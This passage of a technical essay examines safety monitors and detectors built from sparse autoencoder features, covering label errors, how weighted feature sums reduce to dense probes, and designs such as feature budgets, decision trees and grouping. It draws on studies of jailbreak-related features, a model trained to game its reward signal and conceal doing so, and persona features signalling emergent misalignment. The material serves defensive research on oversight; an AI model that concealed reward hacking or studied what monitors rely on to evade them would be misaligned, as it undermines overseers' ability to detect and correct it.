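and for twenty labels it is 0.12. To be 90% sure of all ten, the developer would need each label to be right about 99% of the time.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model usually writes all the labels from the same text. If errors occur together, the chance that all ten labels are right is higher than if they were independent, up to 90%, but on average one label in ten is still wrong. Averaging can make a score more stable, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate, because the reviewer reads them one at a time.

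How much a wrong label matters depends on the other labels in the list. If eight of ten concern threats, the reviewer will get the right idea even if one of the eight is wrong. If all ten concern unrelated subjects, the reviewer can't use the others to spot the mistake. In either case, a wrong label hardly matters if its feature contributes only 0.01 to the score.

Some features may have no meaning that a short label could capture. Liu and Deng tested whether the tokens that each feature pushes the model to predict form a coherent group. By the researchers' thresholds, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. A feature can fail this test and still fire on a recognisable kind of text, so these figures don't measure how often labels are wrong. But they do suggest that a list of a thousand features will include many whose role in the model nobody can describe.

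### Musicians, soft drinks and jailbreaks

Real sets of features can be much less tidy than the harassment example. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) inspected 25 features of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen for how consistently their values on a harmful request changed when a jailbreak surrounded it. They compared the features' Neuronpedia labels with descriptions in Boggust and colleagues' structured language. The table shortens a few of these labels and descriptions.

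| Rank | Neuronpedia label | Structured description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom of speech and assembly | Legal restrictions on speech and expression |
| 2 | Text associated with web links or citations | Any text |
| 3 | Music artists and their accomplishments | No match |
| 4 | Health-conscious beverages | Beverage market demand and trends |
| 8 | Societal and economic impacts | Extreme degree |

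The two descriptions agree well for the first feature and roughly for the fourth. The team found no pattern for the second. The third seemed out of place until they read the passages that activate it, many of which mentioned dangerous behaviour, harm or other sensitive topics. A reviewer who saw only "music artists" in a list of contributions would probably dismiss the feature as noise. Four of the 25 features had no example passages on Neuronpedia. Assogba and colleagues conclude that explaining behaviour by interpreting individual features remains quite challenging.

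All 25 features had lower values inside a jailbreak, and only six fired on any of the jailbreaks in the training data. This causes a problem for contributions. A monitor that used these features to detect jailbreaks would need to treat their *absence* as evidence, by giving them negative weights and raising the offset. But a feature that doesn't fire has the value zero, so its contribution is zero, and the reviewer would not see it in the list. One solution is to compare each value with the feature's average $\bar{m}_i$ over some set of ordinary texts:

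$$c_i = w_i\,(m_i - \bar{m}_i)$$

With a weight of −0.1, an average of 10 and a value of 0, the result is +1.0, and the feature goes to the top of the list. The reviewer then has to understand an alert caused by the unusual absence of musicians. The result also depends on the comparison texts, because plain harmful requests and everyday traffic would give different averages, and so different explanations for the same alert.

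The team selected these features to change the model's behaviour and did not build a detector from them. Features chosen to separate harmful from harmless texts might well be easier to interpret.

### Forty-three signs of concealment

Another set of features comes from a test model based on Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers trained to exploit biases in its reward signal and to conceal that it was doing so. An independent researcher compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, in which one response hid the objective and the other admitted it. For each response, the researcher averaged the activations over all tokens and converted the result into 65,536 features. The researcher reported that 43 features were significantly more active in the concealing responses, even after a strict correction for testing so many features.

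The researcher read the strongest examples for two of these features. One fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and the other on responses that praise the question and then move away from it. Neither by itself indicates concealment, as plenty of honest answers begin by praising the question. The researcher did not build a detector, so we don't know how well the 43 features would work together. Even if a weighted sum of them worked perfectly, the reviewer would get a list of verbal habits and would have to infer the hidden objective from it.

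The researcher also ran the comparison on the original Llama model, without the deceptive training. The feature for praise and deflection still separated the responses, but the difference in average value was about half as large (0.020, compared with 0.040). Another feature showed almost no difference in the original model but a clear one (0.017) in the deceptive model. So the 43 features partly detect the wording of evasive answers, which would look much the same in any model, and partly detect effects of the deceptive training. A reviewer could not use the contributions in an alert to distinguish between the two.

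The exact number of features is uncertain because one of the five that the published results show in detail has a p-value of about 0.0000045, above the stated cut-off of 0.00000076. The difference between the two kinds of response disappeared when the researcher included the rest of the conversation, so a monitor that pooled over the whole exchange could miss it.

### How a weighted sum becomes a dense probe

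With enough terms, a weighted combination can end up as a dense probe in all but name. Before the SAE's encoder replaces negative numbers with zero, feature $i$ has the value $e_i \cdot x + b_i$ on a token with activation $x$. Suppose a detector uses these earlier values and reads a single token, with no pooling. Its score is

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i\,(e_i \cdot x + b_i) = \Big(b + \sum_i w_i b_i\Big) + \Big(\sum_i w_i e_i\Big)\cdot x$$

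The first bracket is a single number, $c$. The second is a vector, $v$, with one entry for each entry of the activation $x$. The score is then $c + v \cdot x$, which is the formula for a dense probe.

The features still have labels, but we can no longer learn much about the detector from them, because many different sets of weights give the same $v$. Take an activation with two entries and three features with encoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The weights (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1) all give $v = (2, 2)$. One detector uses only the first two features, another uses only the third, and the last uses all three, but they give the same score on every text once their offsets are adjusted. The near-duplicates A and B were a simple case of this. If the dictionary has 16,000 features and the activation has 2,000 entries, there are at least 14,000 independent ways to change the weights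 without changing any score.

Setting inactive features to zero prevents this collapse. Features that don't fire on a token drop out of the sum, so the vector $v$ depends on which ones do. A feature-based detector is in effect a large collection of dense probes, and the set of active features determines which probe applies. Max-pooling adds another difference because each feature may take its value from a different token.

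Tillman and Mossing tested how much this matters for performance. Their SAE sets all but a few values on each token to zero, which discards some information, so they also built detectors from the values before this step. On film reviews, such a detector did about as well at the last token as a dense probe. This is unsurprising given the derivation, which shows that the detector is itself a dense probe whose direction must be a combination of the selected features' encoder directions. The result suggests that for this task the features provided a useful set of directions, and that making them sparse did not improve accuracy. However, this is only one task, and most of the information in it seems to be at the last token.

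Max-pooled detectors showed no substantial difference in accuracy between using feature values from before and after the step that sets most of them to zero. These detectors aren't dense probes, because taking a maximum isn't linear, but their accuracy doesn't seem to depend on most values being zero. A developer who has to explain alerts should therefore pool the later values, which lose little or no accuracy and keep features that never fired out of the list of contributors. With the earlier values, every selected feature contributes to every score, often with a negative value that its label wasn't written to describe.

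The conversion also works in the other direction. The SAE rebuilds the activation $x$ as $\hat{x}$, a sum of feature directions $d_i$ multiplied by their values $z_i$, so anyone can split up the score of an existing dense probe:

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Each term in the sum except the last is a labelled contribution, and the last is the part of the score that the features can't account for. Developers who choose a dense probe for its accuracy can therefore still give reviewers a list of labelled contributions. That list will have all the problems described above, plus an unlabelled remainder, which may be largest on the unfamiliar texts where Smith and colleagues found that reconstruction reduced accuracy the most.

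### Understanding the parts and predicting the whole

Lipton's distinction between two kinds of transparency helps explain why a readable list may not be enough. A model has *decomposability* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has *simulatability* if a person can work through every step from the inputs and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time.

A single-feature detector with a good label is both decomposable and simple enough to work out by hand. A sum of a thousand well-labelled features can be decomposable, but nobody could work out its score by hand. A dense probe is neither, because its inputs have no individual meanings. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models are inherently interpretable, and points out that a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

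*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same categories but defines decomposability more strictly, requiring that people can analyse the components independently. A weighted combination may fail this test even if every label is perfect. Nobody can interpret the weight of −1 on "fiction" without knowing that "violence" is also in the sum.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested whether people understand a model less well as it gains features. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some could see the model's weights and others could not. The two models gave the same rounded predictions on the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

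Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, and those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Seeing the weights also made it harder to catch a serious mistake. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights, and therefore the cause of the error, stayed closer to the wrong price than people who couldn't.

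Other experiments had mixed results. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people recognised the more accurate model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how the output of a simple linear model based on word counts changed. Explanations of the model's predictions did not help them predict its output on new texts, and they did only slightly better than guessing. So reviewers may learn less about a monitor than its designers expect, even from a short list of contributions.

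A limited search found no experiment of this kind on safety monitors built from SAE features. The apartment results are only a rough guide to how well reviewers would do. The participants were members of the public, and a trained reviewer might cope with more than eight features. On the other hand, apartment features such as bathrooms are familiar, while a reviewer has to work with labels that may be wrong, and possibly with hundreds of them.

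Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had overwhelmed people and kept them from noticing the odd apartments. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a short note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and seeing the weights was then essentially no longer a disadvantage. A monitor might similarly show a warning above the list of contributions when a text looks unlike anything in the training data.

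## What readable features are used for

A monitor's named features can be useful individually even when nobody can explain its whole score. Developers can use them to find flaws in the training data or predict where the monitor will fail, and reviewers can use them to sort alerts or justify a decision to the person it affects. Most of the evidence is about flaws in data, though a few predictions of failures have also been confirmed. The only evidence on sorting alerts is a small pilot study of a related tool, and there seems to be no test of whether feature-based reasons help the people affected. Commercial use has added little evidence so far, since Goodfire's account of the Rakuten detector doesn't report what anyone learned from reading its features.

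### Flaws in the training data

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training texts, even if it is unrelated to harm. Bricken and colleagues found an example in their bioweapons classifiers when they read the texts that activated the most important features. One feature fired on instructions to format a text like an academic publication. It had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated these instructions as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

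Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous, so the team counted how often the feature fired in each dataset. In three of the synthetic datasets, it fired in 10% to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless. This pattern existed in the training data but would not hold elsewhere. The feature-based classifier and the dense probe shared this weakness.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. When the team set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on all but two of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. A developer who relied on the synthetic scores would have kept the feature, because the synthetic test prompts had the same false pattern as the training prompts.

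Smith and colleagues found their question-mark feature in a similar way, by looking through the features with the largest difference in means. They learned from it that only their harmless prompts included questions. A detector that treated questions as harmless would have tended to miss harmful requests phrased as questions. They also found features for other differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

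Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with questions if they had used only dense probes, unless they had read the data by hand. They also point out that the features don't have to come from the monitored model, because the flaw is in the data. A developer could run the training texts through a small open model that has a public SAE and fix any flaws this reveals before training a probe on a larger model.

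Features can also expose wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, for one of their tasks. A feature from an SAE with a million features detected ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC of 0.76. The team read the sentences labelled grammatical that made it fire, and many looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

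To check the labels, the team had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. An earlier check with native English speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been too strict, but even 13% means that many labels are doubtful.

The team then trained three detectors on the original labels and scored them against the majority verdicts. The single feature, a combination of 128 features and a dense probe were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single feature did best, followed by the combination, and the dense probe did considerably worse. This is probably because a detector with many weights can learn the labelling errors, while a single-feature detector has little more than a threshold to fit. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the single feature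 must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It was therefore the best of the three for finding labelling errors, though it was no better overall at detecting bad grammar.

Another task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT-3.5 from text by people. One feature reached an AUROC of 0.82. Its automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but the texts that activated it showed that it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The study's detectors read only the last token, so the team checked how the texts ended. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a detector could do well without learning anything about how AI writes.

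In a third case from the same study, a feature labelled as mathematical or programming notation was the best feature on three tasks built from news articles, with an AUROC of about 0.99 on each. The team concluded that the feature separated the articles by length.

### Could a dense probe find the same flaws?

Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether they had needed features to make these discoveries. For the grammar task, they listed the sentences labelled "grammatical" that the dense probe rated most likely to be ungrammatical. Those sentences also looked like labelling errors, and the tobacco sentence was in the top five of both lists. For the AI-text task, they ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it scored punctuation highest.

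A developer without an SAE could therefore have found both flaws by reading the texts on which a dense probe fires most, without the work of training an SAE and labelling its features. This is a serious objection to using features, because in this study they were no more accurate than ordinary methods and their main remaining advantage was readability. Kantamneni and colleagues say that proper baselines overturned some of their own early conclusions that had favoured SAEs. Smith and colleagues accept that reading a dense probe's top texts might have worked on their data too.

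One weakness of the objection is that the features came first in both cases, so the team already knew what to look for in the dense probe's results. Features are also easy to look up in public tools such as Neuronpedia, whereas a developer has to collect the top texts for each new dense probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own answer is that a dense probe gives one blended pattern, while features can separate several. Suppose the training data has two flaws, and the probe has learned the score

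$$s = 3p + q$$

where $p$ is 1 if a text ends in a full stop and $q$ is 1 if it contains brackets. Texts with both score 4, those with only a full stop score 3, and those with only brackets score 1. The texts at the top of the list will have both, along with anything else they happen to share, and the reader can't tell which part raised the score. Two separate features would give two lists, one of texts that end in full stops and one of texts with brackets. Someone with only the dense probe could fix the full stops, retrain and read the new list, but would have to repeat this for every flaw.

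The team presents this as a theoretical advantage and doesn't measure it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, provide some indirect evidence. They looked for pairs of features that fire on the same texts more often than chance would predict, even though their labels have little in common. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

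$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\left(p_{ij} / (p_i\, p_j)\right)}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of texts on which feature $i$ fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always fire together. If two independent features each fire on 20 of 1,000 texts, they overlap on less than one text on average. If they overlap on ten, the value is 0.70.

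The team tested the method by adding ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones to create false correlations. In one case the added texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, and in another they discussed baseball in slang. The features recovered the planted correlations, while a language model that read the same texts found them unreliably and sometimes missed them when the team shuffled the order. This supports the claim that features can pick out specific patterns, even rare ones, without anyone first sorting the texts into two classes. But the experiment compared features with a language model, so it doesn't settle whether they find more flaws than a dense probe would.

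Searching so many features also produces false leads. The dictionary had 61,521 labelled features, which make about 1.9 billion pairs. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), chance produces many apparent correlations when researchers examine thousands of features. If 10,000 irrelevant features each have a 1% chance of passing a test, about 100 will pass.

A feature that raises a suspicion is therefore only a reason to look at the data. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that once someone has named the concept, they can check for it directly and no longer need the activations. After the question-mark feature raised the suspicion, for example, anyone could count the question marks in the two datasets. That count would have been right even if the feature had missed half of them, whereas a monitor that relied on the feature would have missed half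 of its cases. Peng and colleagues use this difference to explain why SAEs have done poorly at detecting concepts researchers specify in advance but better at finding ones nobody had thought of.

### Reading a few features of a large combination

None of these discoveries required explaining a whole score. Bricken and colleagues read the most important features of a fitted classifier, Smith and colleagues looked at the top of a ranking, and Kantamneni and colleagues labelled the best of 128 candidates for each task. A developer with a thousand-feature monitor can likewise read only the top 20 features and look for any that shouldn't matter. One formatting feature with a large weight is enough to justify checking the data.

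A combination therefore keeps some diagnostic value even when its score is too complicated to explain. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than finding something, because a false pattern may be spread over many small weights, and a large weight can mislead for the reasons given in the last section.

The safest way to repair a known flaw is to fix the data, as Smith and colleagues did. *SAFER* (2025) uses features for the repair as well. It scores pairs of answers by 32 safety-related features and discards the lowest-scoring pairs before training new reward models, which rate a language model's answers.

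Another option is to switch off the feature that causes the problem. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark for this, in which researchers train a classifier to predict people's professions from data where profession and gender are correlated. They then set the gender features to zero and measure accuracy on balanced data. The repair works only to the extent that the dictionary separates gender from profession. If other features also carry gender, the classifier still relies partly on it, and if the gender features also carry information about profession, removing them makes the classifier worse at predicting profession.

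### Predicting failures

It is easier to explain a failure after it happens than to predict it. Kantamneni and colleagues used a "living room" feature to explain why their detector did badly on French text, but only after they had seen the poor score. The academic-formatting feature was more useful because it led Bricken and colleagues to suspect a failure, which they then confirmed.

Jiang and colleagues made and tested a prediction about a language model's behaviour. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open chat model, they found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts were correlated with features for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching for correlations had missed this pattern.

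The team then wrote new prompts to see whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit. The model used the phrase when a maths problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes on coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without this training, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the dataset's creators had given to the model that generated the answers. The procedure that revealed this harmless quirk could also reveal a harmful one.

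A feature can also give an early warning while a model is being trained on bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that start to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A "toxic persona" feature became active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect and the models still scored 0% on the study's misbehaviour test. The scores rose above zero as the share of incorrect data increased. The feature was also more active in a model trained to game its reward, which scored 0% on the same test.

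Such a warning depends on choosing the right feature to watch. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cautions that its process for selecting features is expensive and subjective, and may miss relevant features whose descriptions don't obviously concern misalignment.

### Sorting alerts

Features could help a reviewer deal with similar alerts together. Suppose a monitor raises 400 alerts, of which 240 (60%) are false. A feature for hospital hygiene fired in 60 of the 400, and 57 of those 60 (95%) were false. The reviewer has found a common source of false alarms, and the developer can add harmless hospital texts to the training data. Dismissing the whole group would be a mistake, though, because three of its alerts were real.

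*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that ranks features in much this way. For each feature, the tool calculates how often the classifier was wrong on the texts where the feature fires. Users can also look for a particular mistake, such as science articles classified as business. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs each spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore a classifier of news articles.

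The students generally found the rankings helpful, but the tool showed only short passages around the token where a feature peaked. For some features with high error rates, they couldn't tell from these passages whether the classifier or the original label was wrong. A passage copied into the tool's test box might not activate the feature the same way, because the feature's value can depend on text outside the passage. Most students also wanted to see all the features that fired on a text, and some doubted the quality of the SAE.

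The pilot tested the tool's usability but didn't measure whether it made anyone faster or more accurate. Its results suggest that a reviewer of safety alerts would need the full exchange as well as the feature labels, so sorting might save less review time than it seems to.

### Justifying a decision

People accused of something, or whose request a monitor blocks, may want to know why. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this need for detectors of AI-written text, which can affect students, job applicants and academic reviewers. Older explanation methods show which words influenced a detector, but not why those words matter. The paper's detector lists the features that contributed most to its result and describes each in a sentence or less. It uses only features whose descriptions predict their activity well enough on test texts.

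The error rates show why good reasons are needed. The study reports recall for its general detectors at a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about ten out of 200 students who had all written their own essays.

An accurately described feature may still be a bad reason to flag a text. Suppose a detector trained on the flawed ChatGPT data flagged a student's essay because it ended in a full stop. If the student saw that reason, they could object that most essays do. A dense probe's score alone would give them nothing specific to dispute. But the feature's automatic label was about statistics and measurements, so a student shown that label might have defended the numbers in the essay instead. Testing the label could catch that mistake, but someone would still have to judge whether ending in a full stop is evidence that ChatGPT wrote the essay.

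If a safety monitor's explanation is detailed enough for an innocent user to contest a block, it could also show a malicious user what the monitor relies on. A company might therefore give the full list of features to an internal reviewer who handles appeals, and tell the user only the general reason for the block.

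## Designs that keep part of the readability

Developers can combine features and still keep a monitor partly readable. They can limit the number of features, arrange a few of them in a rule, leave out those with poor labels, or show related ones as a group. They can also use a large combination to raise alerts and use readable features only to explain those alerts. All of these designs give up some accuracy or some clarity.

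### A feature budget

The simplest compromise is to limit the number of features, $k$. The developer fits detectors with increasing $k$, measures each one's recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and stops when extra features no longer raise recall much. The table gives invented results for a monitor allowed to flag 0.1% of harmless texts.

| k | Recall, familiar prompts | Recall, reworded prompts |
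|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 41% |
| 5 | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 87% | 70% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% |
| 50 | 91% | 81% |
| 100 | 91% | 82% |

On familiar prompts, the curve flattens at about 20 features. Going from 20 to 50 adds one percentage point, which is five texts if the test set has 500 harmful ones, and could easily be chance. On reworded prompts, the same step adds five points and the curve flattens only at 50, so a developer who looked only at the familiar prompts would stop adding features too early.

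Kantamneni and colleagues plotted AUROC against $k$ for each of their tasks, and it kept rising on almost all of them. A few tasks had a sharp jump at some value of $k$, but most improved fairly smoothly. A smooth curve has no obvious stopping point, so the developer should decide beforehand how much extra recall would justify another ten labels.

An average curve can also hide a kind of harm that the detector misses completely. If 1% of the harmful test texts are about stalking, a perfect stalking feature can add at most one percentage point to recall, so the developer may cut it along with the other features on the flat part of the curve. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of harm would reveal the gap.

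*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a limit on the number of features for each document rather than for the whole detector, because someone checking a single result only needs to read the features that fired on that document. The team adjusted the L1 penalty until 30 to 100 features contributed to a typical result, then chose the most accurate setting in that range. The finished detectors for general text, which used only features with accurate labels, averaged between 42 and 107 contributing features per document. That is still a lot to read, considering that people in the apartment-price experiments did badly with eight weights.

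### A small decision tree

A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a harassment monitor first checks whether a feature for threats fired. If it did, the monitor checks a feature for fiction; if not, it checks a feature for insults aimed at a person. This tree has a depth of two because each text goes through two tests. One sentence can describe the whole detector: it raises an alert for a threat outside fiction, or for a personal insult without a threat.

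Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees in their bioweapons study. They show an example of depth two that uses three features, each about a different aspect of dangerous pathogens. The thresholds were close to zero, so each test essentially checked whether a feature had fired, and a reviewer can read the tree as a rule.

Trees of depth five did best on the team's validation data. A tree of that depth can contain up to 31 tests, but any one text goes through only five, so a single alert is quick to explain even if nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. The tree did worse than logistic regression. Trees built on features did better than trees built on raw activations, as the team expected if features have single meanings.

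Some of the loss comes from ignoring how strongly a feature fired. A tree is also fragile, because one miss at the first test sends a text down the wrong branch, whereas in a weighted sum other features might make up for it. A depth-two tree can produce only four different scores, while the threshold on a weighted sum can move by any amount. If one branch of the tree contains 0.2% of harmless texts and the developer can accept only 0.05%, the developer has to give up the whole branch or change one of its tests.

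A decision tree can treat a combination of features, such as a threat within fiction, differently from the sum of its parts. This may not matter much on some tasks. In the work on AI-text detectors, logistic regression on the same features generally did about as well as a method that adds up 150 trees.

People can also write the rules themselves. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) builds monitors from small named elements of a model's activations, such as "making a threat" and "payment processing". A rule that requires both might detect extortion without flagging every invoice. The paper reports that such rules improve precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and make monitors easier to adapt to a particular field. The logic of a hand-written rule is explicit, but its alerts are only as reliable as the detection of each element.

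### Removing features with irrelevant labels

Another approach is to read the labels of the selected features and remove any unrelated to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three shifted tasks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the eight features with the largest difference in means. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the labels by relevance, with instructions to rank features lower if they looked likely to mislead on the shifted data. The team built detectors from the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

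Cutting from eight features to one raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.052 for the logic task and 0.024 for the "living room" task. The paper's main text says that AUROC also "increases" by 0.077 on the third task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, but this is almost certainly a mistake for "decreases". The text concludes from the change that the task needs all eight features, the appendix says that pruning failed on this task, and the caption of the accompanying plot says that only two of the three tasks improved.

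The gains were small, and the labels did not reliably indicate which features would keep working. The table shows four of the eight features for the "living room" task, with shortened labels.

| o1's rank | Label | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 7 | Technical terms and components | 0.92 | 0.45 |
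| 8 | Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The laboratory feature, which o1 ranked last, did best of the eight on the French text. The feature for rooms, which looks relevant, did slightly worse than chance. The rank correlation between o1's ranking and AUROC in French is 0.75 for the first seven features, but including the laboratory feature lowers it to 0.17. The team suggests that the laboratory feature's label may be poor, or that the feature picks up some quirk of the test set.

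People can also disagree about what is irrelevant. In the AI-text study, one feature fires on double colons after bold headings. It appeared in only 11 human-written reviews of scientific papers but in more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. A bioweapons monitor shouldn't rely on formatting, but the team argues that a consistent formatting habit may be fair evidence that an AI wrote a text. They leave the decision about whether to use it to whoever runs the detector.

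### Removing features with inaccurate labels

The same study's main filter removes features whose labels don't predict when the features fire. The study used public SAEs for four layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,500 features in total. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote each label from ten documents, then used the label to estimate how strongly the feature fired on each of 50 documents. The feature's score was the rank correlation between the estimated and actual strengths, and only features that scored above 0.7 went into the logistic regression.

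This filter should remove many polysemantic features. If a feature fires on both tax law and birdsong, a label that mentions only tax law will give bad predictions for documents about birds, so the filter will probably remove the feature. The team argues that earlier detectors built on a whole dictionary couldn't give faithful explanations because they had no such filter.

How much the filter reduced recall depended on the SAEs. The table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate, on texts like the training data and on a test set less like it.

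| Detector | Familiar, all features | Familiar, filtered | Unfamiliar, all features | Unfamiliar, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, public SAEs | 84.0% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 61.3% |
| Original model, SAEs fine-tuned on the task's texts | 86.8% | 81.4% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| Model fine-tuned to detect AI text, SAEs fine-tuned to match | 98.1% | 96.7% | 47.8% | 49.1% |

Filtering lowered recall on unfamiliar text by 20 points with the public SAEs but did not lower it with the SAEs fine-tuned on the task's texts. This may be because 66% of the fine-tuned SAEs' features passed the filter, compared with 51% of the public SAEs' features. The fine-tuned model itself, without an SAE, had a recall of 98.9% on familiar text and 53.2% on unfamiliar text.

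Two of the readable detectors performed much better on unfamiliar text than the fine-tuned model did. But the comparison doesn't include a dense probe on the original model's activations. The team suspects that the original model already separates human and AI text along simple directions. If so, a dense probe might have done just as well.

The team also checked whether the labels could predict the effect of editing a text. For one feature at a time, Gemini rewrote a document to remove only what the label described. If the label is right, the detector's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed. The rank correlation between the score change and the feature's contribution was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on general text. Some common features in general text respond to punctuation, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning. Filtering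 by label score improved the correlation in every comparison.

A label can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably write just "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A reviewer who trusts a label that is too broad will expect the feature to fire on texts where it doesn't, and will overestimate what the monitor can catch.

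### Grouping related features

In a likely example of feature splitting, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five coffee features in one SAE, with labels that were little help in telling them apart. A reviewer gains little from five separate contributions for coffee, so the monitor can add them up under one name:

$$C_G = \sum_{i \in G} w_i\, m_i$$

Here $G$ is the group, and each term is one member's contribution. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses the same kind of sum for models with very many inputs. If every feature belongs to exactly one group, the group totals add up to the same score as the separate contributions. A feature in two groups would count twice, and leftover features can form their own group. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives an example from credit data, in which counts of payments less than three months overdue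 and more than three months overdue naturally belong together.

Group totals help when the training data doesn't determine individual weights. In the earlier example of near-duplicate features A and B, three pairs of weights gave the same score but very different contributions. If both features fire on insults and the monitor shows one total for "insults", that total is the same for all three pairs.

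| Weights (A, B) | Total when A = 0.8, B = 0.8 | Total when A = 0.8, B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| (0, 3) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| (5, −2) | 2.4 | 2.8 |

When the features have the same value, the reviewer sees a total of 2.4 for insults whichever weights the fit produced. The total depends on those weights when the values differ, so grouping works best for features that nearly always fire together.

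Different methods of finding the features in a group can give different results. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) compares two ways of finding features related to weddings. Both found "marriage" and "wife". Searching for similar decoder directions also found "parents" and "siblings", while searching for similar effects on the model's output also found "bride and groom", "ceremony" and "wedding invitation". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses graph clustering to find families made up of one broad feature and several narrower ones.

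A language model can also form groups from the labels. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this to explain how a model reached a particular answer. GPT-5 mini named groups for the 50 most influential features, sorted the rest into those groups in batches, and merged or dropped groups in a final pass. The process cost about \$0.05 for 40 to 80 features and \$0.60 for about 585.

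In a test of the groups, a language model was given a group's description and ten feature labels, and had to pick the one label that belonged to the group. It picked correctly 81% of the time for groups formed from the top 50 features, compared with 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random groups. But on arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the steps the model is known to use.

A group's name can hide a member that doesn't belong. Suppose the group "threats" contains a feature labelled "aggressive language" that actually fires on sports commentary. On a football report, that feature contributes 1.0 and the group's other features contribute nothing, but the reviewer sees "threats: 1.0". In an ungrouped list, the reviewer could look up the token where the feature peaked and find a sentence about one team crushing another. Patel and colleagues' test would probably miss such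 a mistake in a large group. When they grouped every feature, the average group had 26 members, so one wrong member would hardly affect the score.

Polysemantic features don't fit neatly into any group. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes one from a small SAE that fires on electrical transformers, the Transformers toys and films, mathematical transforms and the idea of change. A monitor for attacks on power grids might put it under "electrical equipment", and a question about toy robots would then raise that group's total. Large contributions can also cancel out within a group, as when 2.0 and −1.9 add up to 0.1. Showing the features with the largest positive and negative contributions next to each total would reduce both problems.

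A developer can go further and use groups of features as the detector's inputs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of training data, clusters features and scores each cluster by the average value of its members or by the share of them that fire. A detector could fit one weight per group, which would remove the ambiguity between near-duplicates but give every member the same weight. Averaging also weakens rare signals. If one feature in a group of ten has the value 10 and the rest are zero, the group's score is 1.

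### Two stages

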